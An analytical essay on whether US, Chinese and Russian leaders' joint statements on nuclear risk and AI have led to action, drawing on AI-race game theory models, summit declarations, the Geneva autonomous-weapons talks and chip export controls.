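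A week later, the announced dialogue had no date. Ryabkov called the declaration a common denominator and a possible starting point, but saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He also insisted that nuclear risks could not be discussed apart from everything else that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. By 26 November, Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov was saying that the three foreign ministries would keep working on the issues, but that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised to carry out the leaders' consensus through working channels, a Chinese scholar says in HTV's *Thượng đỉnh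 Mỹ-Trung-Nga phát thông điệp về hợp tác*.

A day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that it would be a significant outcome if the leaders committed to starting expert dialogues and gave clear directives to do so. The leaders made the commitment, but nothing they or their aides said in the following week amounted to a directive.

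Officials of the five nuclear powers already have a forum for such talks, the P5 process. They have met irregularly since 2010, most recently in New York in early October 2026, but none of the governments has said what they discussed there. American and Chinese officials have also talked quietly about a US allegation that China conducted a small nuclear test in June 2020. CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). A lack of places to talk therefore can't have held the three governments back.

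China's objection to transparency is harder to overcome. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on enough weapons surviving an attack. Portal Obronny argues that because China's arsenal is small, the data inspectors need would also serve as a list of targets. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, and it is worse for the side with fewer weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the former New START limit, because China would be unlikely to exceed it even if it loaded all its launchers. Such a limit would require almost nothing of China, and the essay concedes that it could become unstable without verification.

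The same essay's more practical proposal is that China, Russia and the United States warn each other before missile launches. Russia already has such an agreement with each of the other two, but China and the United States have none with each other. China has rejected calls for new agreements of this kind, but it voluntarily warned the United States before it tested long-range missiles over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A promise to keep giving these warnings would reveal almost nothing about where China's weapons are, and the United States would find out at the next launch whether China had kept it.

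## Whether a common goal could slow an AI race

The nuclear maxim is about a loss that both sides want to avoid. Some researchers who study advanced AI have proposed that rivals also declare a gain they would share. If each side expected to benefit whoever built the most powerful systems first, each would have less reason to neglect safety in order to win.

### From a vision to a plan

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Under his common good principle, people should develop such AI only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle doesn't specify who would receive how much. Bostrom also suggested, more specifically, that AI companies promise in advance to distribute profits above a very high level to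 everyone. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed this into a proposed contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Courts could enforce such a contract against a company, but not reliably against a superpower.

In the research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe called for states as well as companies to have a "simple, compelling, broadly appealing vision of the benefits from cooperation." He thought safe development could bring such large benefits, and unsafe development such large harms, that it would be "foolish to squabble over relative gains" if doing so made safe development less likely. He also thought it might be possible to commit now to redistributing future wealth, because nobody yet knows who will have it and extra wealth matters less to those who are already rich.

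Dafoe listed six conditions that make international cooperation on AI more likely, and judged that AI compared poorly with other fields on four of them: states agree on what compliance means, can verify it quickly, face little danger if a rival cheats, and have little incentive to cheat. The commitments would need to address these four, while an appealing vision would help mainly with another condition, that both sides see a strong interest in reaching an agreement.

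In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) tried to show why sharing could be in each side's interest. He considered what would happen if AI multiplied the world's resources a thousandfold, and assumed that the value of resources grows logarithmically, so each doubling is worth the same amount.

Suppose two states each start with half of all resources. They can split the new total evenly, or one can try to take 90% of it. The last column of the table assumes that a state whose attempt fails keeps its original resources.

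| Growth in resources | Effect on the other state if one takes 90% | Chance of success that makes trying worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | It has 70% less than before | Above 41% |
| Thousandfold | It has 200 times as much as before | Above 92% |

In the thousandfold case, taking 90% is worth only about 9% more than taking half, so a small risk of failure is enough to make the larger share not worth pursuing. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian goal alignment*, repeated the claim that the prospect of much greater resources can weaken the incentives for greed and conflict.

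Drexler admitted in 2018 that officials could not seriously discuss such abundance. He wanted experts to draft agreements in unofficial talks. Governments would then have an alternative to racing when AI visibly began to transform the economy, and each would know that the others knew about it. This would help them coordinate on restraint, as in the stag hunt, without revealing anyone's intentions.

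His calculation leaves out relative gains, which matter because a state with 900 units might be able to conquer one with 100. Drexler recognized that people object to others' wealth and power because those who have them often use them at other people's expense. He hoped that advanced technology would allow defensive systems that threaten no one. In that case, the promise of abundance can reassure a rival only if something else has already dealt with its fear of attack.

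### How enmity leads teams to cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
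4. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The letter *e* stands for enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A small *µ* means that cutting corners matters more than skill.

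Suppose two teams with *µ* = 0.4 are racing, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 50%, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 1 percentage point raises its chance of winning by 2.5 points. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 the team gains 0.0125. It also loses 0.005, because its risk is 1 point higher in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut safety. At an enmity of 0.25, the gain is only about 0.003, which is smaller than the loss, so both teams raise safety instead.

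The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ* / (2*e*), which here is 0.2 / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 100% | 0% |

Even at the maximum enmity of 1, each team's average payoff would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 if both chose full safety. But each team would then have a reason to take fewer precautions.

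In this example, a common goal has little effect on bitter rivals. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.8 reduces the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, while lowering enmity from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces that chance from 50% to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues mention "agreeing to common aims" as one way to reduce enmity, along with building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Their model doesn't show how an agreement would do this, because enmity is fixed from the start. For a common goal to work, each side has to believe it would do well even if it lost. Suppose losing is normally worth nothing, but both governments promise that the winner will share enough to make losing worth 0.8. If each thinks the promise has a 50% chance of being kept, losing is worth 0.4 on average. Enmity is then 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 67%. To reduce that chance to 20%, each government would have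 to be about 94% sure the winner would share.

How much the winner has to share depends on whether Drexler is right about the value of resources. Suppose resources grow a thousandfold, the winner keeps 90%, and a disaster would leave both sides where they started. If the value of resources grows logarithmically, enmity is 0.29 and the chance of disaster is 32%. If each additional unit is equally valuable, as it might be when resources are used for military power, enmity is 0.89 and the chance of disaster is 78%.

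In the stag hunt, a credible promise to share would lower *w*, because being overtaken would do less harm. It would also raise *b*, because a state would gain less by overtaking a restrained rival.

### What rivals know and how far apart they are

The two teams in the example knew nothing about their capabilities. The model's formulas give different results when they know more:

| What each team knows | Disaster at enmity 1 | Disaster at enmity 0.25 |
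|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 80% | 20% |
| Only its own | 87% | 79% |
| Everyone's | 87% | 49% |

When capabilities are public, the size of the leading team's lead limits how safe it can be. If it were any safer, the second team would do better by reducing its own safety to overtake it. With a lead of 0.1, the leading team can have a safety level of 10% at an enmity of 1, and 40% at an enmity of 0.25. Reducing enmity therefore still helps, but much less than when nobody knows who is ahead.

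Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so the team with the best score doesn't always win. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. By their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. Rivals who learn they are far apart tend to compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut safety drastically.

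A close race isn't always more dangerous, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022), models states that can wait until they understand a technology better. The state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning. If enmity is high and it is only somewhat behind, it gambles on an unsafe version. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up. Most factors in the model can raise or lower risk depending on the circumstances, but higher enmity never lowers it.

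Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire, because a state may deploy a more powerful version of a technology once that version becomes somewhat safer. Research is more likely to backfire when enmity is low. A statement that led friendly rivals to share safety research could therefore increase the danger, unless the research made the technology much safer.

People in a laboratory behaved somewhat like the states in this model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. A declaration of a common goal may therefore do little to change the conduct of a state that is still behind.

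In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when companies would slow down out of self-interest. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

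If the risk of disaster from racing is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not, so announcing a common goal changes nothing. If the risk is high, only pacing, or developing no faster than safety knowledge advances, is an equilibrium, and the firms don't need an announced goal. In between, both are equilibria, and an announced goal might help the firms settle on pacing. For example, suppose that joint development at full speed would raise profits by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge advances at half that speed. Pacing then lowers the firms' annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, so they prefer pacing together to racing together only if racing carries the equivalent of at least a 5% yearly risk of disaster.

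Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found instead that ignorance is safest, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can't use information to respond to cheating. Governments that issue a shared goal can respond later, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is the better guide to whether the goal would last. Their model is of firms, but they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

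### When both sides would rather pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when two states would pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a state that races is faster but has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. A state values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's safe win at 1 minus the winner's advantage. This advantage plays the same role as enmity in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but here losing control of the AI can be much worse than losing the race.

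The next table shows how bad losing control has to be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, before a state pauses. The values come from applying their formulas to two equally capable states, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they examine.

| Winner's advantage | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
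| 0.3 | Always | 2.0 |

Both states race below the first threshold and pause above the second. Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt, where Roussel and colleagues think trust and signals of intentions decide the outcome. If a government thinks losing control would be as bad as a safe win would be good, it races when the winner takes everything. If a credible plan to share lowers the winner's advantage to 0.7, it pauses as long as it expects its rival to pause too.

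A large lead creates a different problem, because the state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states paused or both raced, and the winner takes everything. The leader would pause whenever its rival did, but the rival would do the same only if losing control of AI were at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. So a promise to share the winnings needs to persuade the state that is behind, though the leader is most likely to have to keep it.

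The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its result is also narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests, because even when both states pause in the model, one of them eventually wins the race safely. The result therefore supports a slower, more careful race better than it supports a permanent ban.

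### Whether governments think they can share the gains

All of this assumes that states see advanced AI as something they can share. They can share medicines and cheap energy, but not military superiority, which one state can have only if another doesn't. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, partly to keep the Chinese military from using them, a policy that is hard to reconcile with a belief that everyone gains from a rival's progress.

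*A Theory of International AI Coordination* argues that the strategic game between states depends on how they perceive AI's benefits, its harms and the distribution of both. In one such game, called deadlock, each state prefers racing to mutual restraint, so neither trust nor better communication can get them to cooperate.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety is always less secure if its rival continues. The formula has no term for an accident that harms both states. The formula accurately describes a government that cares only about relative power, but it doesn't show that governments are like this.

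The winner's advantage might also not be so large. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the expected benefits of racing are lower than its supporters assume. Rivals may erase much of a state's lead by stealing its AI model or the research behind it. If AI instead improves itself so fast that a lead becomes decisive, it becomes more likely that no government will control the AI. A state persuaded by these arguments would see less reason to race, even without a promise from its rival.

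### Accidents and rivals

Governments would also have to fear an accident enough to accept some risk of falling behind. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They also cite polls in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity and 64% wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These figures don't measure how officials weigh such a disaster against defeat by a rival. Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium.

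The record of governments under pressure is less encouraging. During the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu et al., they remained worried until after the first test. Fear of a German bomb helped push the project forward. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

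*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in a future race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. It adds that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. The legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure, but acknowledges that the idea is appealing because military superiority has often deterred attacks.

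Supporters of racing often argue against a unilateral pause rather than a mutual one. After the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, warned that a unilateral halt would give China an enormous advantage. That is a good reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't show that a mutual pause would be worse than a mutual race.

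A joint statement could help if each government privately fears an accident but thinks the other cares only about winning. But that misunderstanding could be hard to correct. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler warns that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, and that diplomatic communication cannot entirely remove this danger. If a government signs a statement about shared safety while building data centers as insurance, its rival may give more weight to the data centers than to the statement.

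### Binding the eventual winner

Even a sincere promise to share runs into the commitment problem, because the winner will be stronger when the time comes to keep the promise. Dafoe hoped that states could commit themselves while they didn't know who would win. Drexler's thousandfold example suggests how long that uncertainty has to last. Suppose states can agree to an even split or race for a 90% share. If we assume logarithmic values and ignore the risk of disaster, a state that had signed the agreement would come to prefer the race once its chance of winning passed 73%.

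This is a good argument for agreeing early, when both sides think they might lose. It is also why an early declaration isn't enough, since a stated goal of benefiting all humanity wouldn't stop a state from changing its mind at 74%.

A plan to share discoveries is more likely to last if the sharing starts before anyone wins the race and can stop when the other side cheats. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modeled a pact, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact is self-enforcing in some circumstances, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two states falls within certain ranges.

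The strongest argument for a stated goal is that it could get two governments to negotiate such an exchange while each still thinks it might lose. They could name the technologies to give up, the discoveries to share and the inspections that would reveal cheating. The strongest objection is that a leading state confident of winning might endorse the goal to slow its rival, then keep delaying the exchange. The rival could test the leading state's intentions by asking for a small transfer immediately, such as access to a safety technique the leading state already uses.

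## What states have jointly declared about AI and what they then did

Governments have mostly issued declarations about AI and have not tried a pact like the one Stafford and Trager modeled. Since 2023, they have signed enough declarations, on AI in general and on its military use, to compare what they signed with what they did afterward.

### Four summits on AI in general

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again, but accepted no limits.

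The states did what they had resolved to do. A group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, and governments held further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Such a report could lead rivals to agree on the facts, which is the common-values channel from the first section. No government had to give anything up to get it.

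In Seoul in May 2024, ministers tried to be more specific by agreeing to work on thresholds at which an AI model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, for example if it could substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed, but China attended without signing. The signatories hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but governments did not agree on any thresholds there.

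Companies got further than governments. Sixteen AI developers promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds before the Paris summit, and four more joined later. By March 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published policies. But the promise was easier to keep because each company could choose its own thresholds.

About 60 signatories, including China and India, endorsed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite reasons. US vice president JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety." The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security.

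In New Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organizations endorsed a declaration mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He evidently saw no conflict between rejecting global governance and signing a voluntary declaration.

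### Declarations on military AI

A separate conference series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action there. They agreed that armed forces should use AI responsibly but made no specific commitments.

At the same conference, the United States proposed a more detailed text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its signatories agree, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems rigorously and to make sure people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first draft also called for human control over all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the version the United States opened for endorsement that November left this out.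 By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

The United States, which wrote the declaration, had to change little to follow it. The Pentagon had required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, and had updated the directive containing that requirement a month before the first draft of the declaration was published. American conduct that matches the declaration is therefore poor evidence that the declaration changed anything.

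The second REAIM conference, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that restored the sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it.

At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint text, and the United States and China declined. The text affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and, where national security allowed, shared information about oversight. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

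### The talks in Geneva

Governments have come closest to writing rules in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties, which can add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 they added one banning blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

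In 2019 the parties agreed on 11 guiding principles, including one that accountability cannot pass from people to machines. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument," according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair told a UN preparatory committee.

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the elements cover weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, but not weapons for which a person has decided the specific target and the time of attack. Under the elements, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. They should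 also guard against operators trusting a machine's judgment too readily.

The experts did not agree on any bans. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that they had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but was missing from the final version.

The parties met from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the result:

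| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision | A text whose legal status stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that a non-binding text would be easier to revise as technology changed and that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents, according to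 ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

The parties closed the conference in the early hours of 21 November by agreeing on wording that each side could interpret differently. Under the decision, experts are to elaborate a text, but the word "negotiate" does not appear. ABC Color nonetheless reported that the 128 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). In Singapore, Trump and Kim had similarly agreed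 on the word "denuclearization" while disagreeing about what it meant.

The Geneva decision still does more than most declarations, because it gives named people a task and a date. The experts next meet on 1 March 2027. But they must work by consensus, so the countries that opposed a binding protocol in 2026 can also block a recommendation for one in 2028.

### Whether agreement thinned

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
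|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | No | No |

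Only the Bletchley, New Delhi and Hague texts have both American and Chinese support, and all three commit states to very little. The Hague text is about armed forces, so a military subject alone did not stop either country from supporting it. China dropped out each time the commitments became more detailed.

American refusals don't fit this pattern as well. The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but refused the Paris statement, which was no more demanding. It also endorsed the REAIM text in 2024 but refused a broadly similar one in 2026. In both cases, a new administration had taken office in between. A change of government can therefore matter more than a change of wording, as Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors implies.

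The number of signatures is also a poor measure of agreement. Hosts decided whom to invite, so Bletchley's 28 countries do not show less support than New Delhi's nearly 90. On 29 October 2026 a UN General Assembly committee passed a specific military resolution, urging CCW parties to move on to negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. Most of the 163 supporters do not build advanced autonomous weapons, so they would give up little by banning them. In 2023 the United States had voted for the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, which mainly asked the secretary-general for a report.

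The September elements are the most useful exception, because neither the United States nor China blocked them even though they are more detailed than any REAIM text on how people should control a weapon. They mostly restate humanitarian law that both countries already accept, and they left open whether anything would be binding. This suggests that depth, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, explains the record better than detail or military subject matter. The major powers accept quite detailed texts that describe what they already do or intend to do, but resist texts that would require them to act differently.

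### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

The clearest and oldest US-Chinese statement on AI came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They issued no joint document, but both governments included the point in their own accounts of the meeting.

Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the REAIM blueprint, which contained a similar sentence along with many other commitments. That sentence was probably not why China declined, since it later agreed to a short statement on that narrow subject. But the United States had already made human control its official policy in 2022, and that policy explains the similar principle Congress wrote into the defense act of December 2024 at least as well as the Lima statement does. China has never described its nuclear command system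 in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the statement changed it. The two governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not hold another before Biden left office.

Talks resumed under Trump. In July 2026, after Trump mentioned possible AI talks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to carry out the consensus the leaders had already reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (both governments' announcements are in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November.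 Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command." In the same speech, he warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

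The understanding on military AI came nine days later, in Shenzhen. In his CNBC interview the next day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes at length, Bessent gave three versions of it:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions."
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

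The first of these rules would cover a single drone choosing a single target. Under the third, a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets, because a human had launched the operation. No government is known to let a machine start a major operation, so the third rule might not require governments to change anything.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control," according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That sentence does not mention the military, and it describes what Xi wanted rather than what the two men agreed. The Chinese government did report an agreement in Shenzhen, but it was to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability," according to Xinhua's *Xi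 meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

The leaders appear to have published no joint text on AI at Shenzhen, although they published one on nuclear war the same day. The Chinese account doesn't contradict Bessent's, and Xi may have agreed to more in private than his officials published. But if American and Chinese officers later disagree about what their presidents accepted, they will have no shared text to consult.

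Both sides had also said most of what is in the two accounts before. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already called for AI to remain under human control, and Xi used much the same language in September 2026, as the headline of *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) shows. In February 2026, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms, a Pentagon spokesman said that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both governments already held these positions, they may have learned little from hearing them again. They had also let the more detailed Geneva elements pass only two months earlier.

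It is unclear whether the two sides agreed even on what to call AI. The White House said in September that they had agreed to call it "super intelligence," but the Chinese state newspaper Global Times still wrote "artificial intelligence" when it reported Xi's remarks in November. The name itself matters little, and China could have adopted it without giving anything up, so the difference is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both agreed to.

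### Whether human control is separate from competition

Bessent argued that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. He said that a rule that no major operation should begin without a human has "nothing to do with competition."

Limits on chips and models determine who has the most capable AI, while a rule requiring human approval governs how each side uses the AI it has. Both governments can compete for the most capable AI and still want to keep a software error from starting a war. Schelling and Halperin described this kind of narrow common interest. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963 while both were building missiles.

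Competition matters more when speed matters. Suppose restraint means having a person approve each attack. Then *w* is what a state loses by waiting for approval when its rival does not, and *b* is what it loses through accidents and weakened command if it removes the person when its rival has not. The numbers in the next table are illustrative.

| Decision | *w* | *b* | Trust threshold | Threshold if better AI cuts *b* to 1 |
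|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a war | 1 | 4 | 20% | 50% |
| Stopping a swarm of drones | 12 | 4 | 75% | 92% |

A government needs little trust in its rival to keep a person in charge of the decision to start a war, because a delay of a few minutes usually does little harm. It needs more trust to keep a person in charge of the defense against a swarm that arrives in seconds, because the same delay could lose the battle. More reliable AI raises the trust needed in both cases because it makes removing the person less dangerous. Competition to build better AI therefore makes human control harder to sustain, even if neither side intends that.

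Bessent's argument is strongest for the third and narrowest version of the understanding. A president who would never let a machine start a war will hold back no matter what his rival does. For him *w* is zero or less, and the understanding can't change his decision, though it could still make his rival less afraid of an automated attack. The argument is weakest for the first version, which would cover the fast decisions that an army might gain most from automating.

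Cheating would also be hard to detect. Satellite images can show how many missile launchers a country has, but not whether a drone waited for permission, and a programmer could remove the approval step with a software update. Each government would have to trust the other during a fast battle, when misplaced trust would do the most harm.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A large cyberattack could be a major military action, and software can carry one out much faster than a person can approve each step. In cyber operations, it is hard to separate the capabilities he wants to compete over from the conduct he wants to restrain.

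Xi may not accept the separation either. In September he told Trump that the U.S.-China relationship should combine cooperation with "moderate competition," according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). If Chinese officials see cooperation and moderate competition as a single bargain, they may treat American trade restrictions as a reason to do less about AI safety.

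### Chips and the speech at APEC

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The rules cover chips in data centers outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. They are interim, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

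The rules don't violate the understanding as Bessent described it. A government worried about how the Chinese military will use AI could want human control and also want China to have fewer chips. The rules are a better test of the broader claim that declaring common goals makes rivals less hostile to each other's progress. If the September dialogue had done that, one might have expected the United States to loosen the restrictions, or at least not to tighten them within two months.

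Earlier statements had no visible effect on chip policy either. The United States widened its chip export controls two weeks before the Bletchley summit in 2023. On 2 December 2024, 16 days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, it restricted sales of advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment. China responded the next day by banning exports of several metals used in electronics to the United States. The largest relaxation, in December 2025, was not preceded by a joint statement on AI. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

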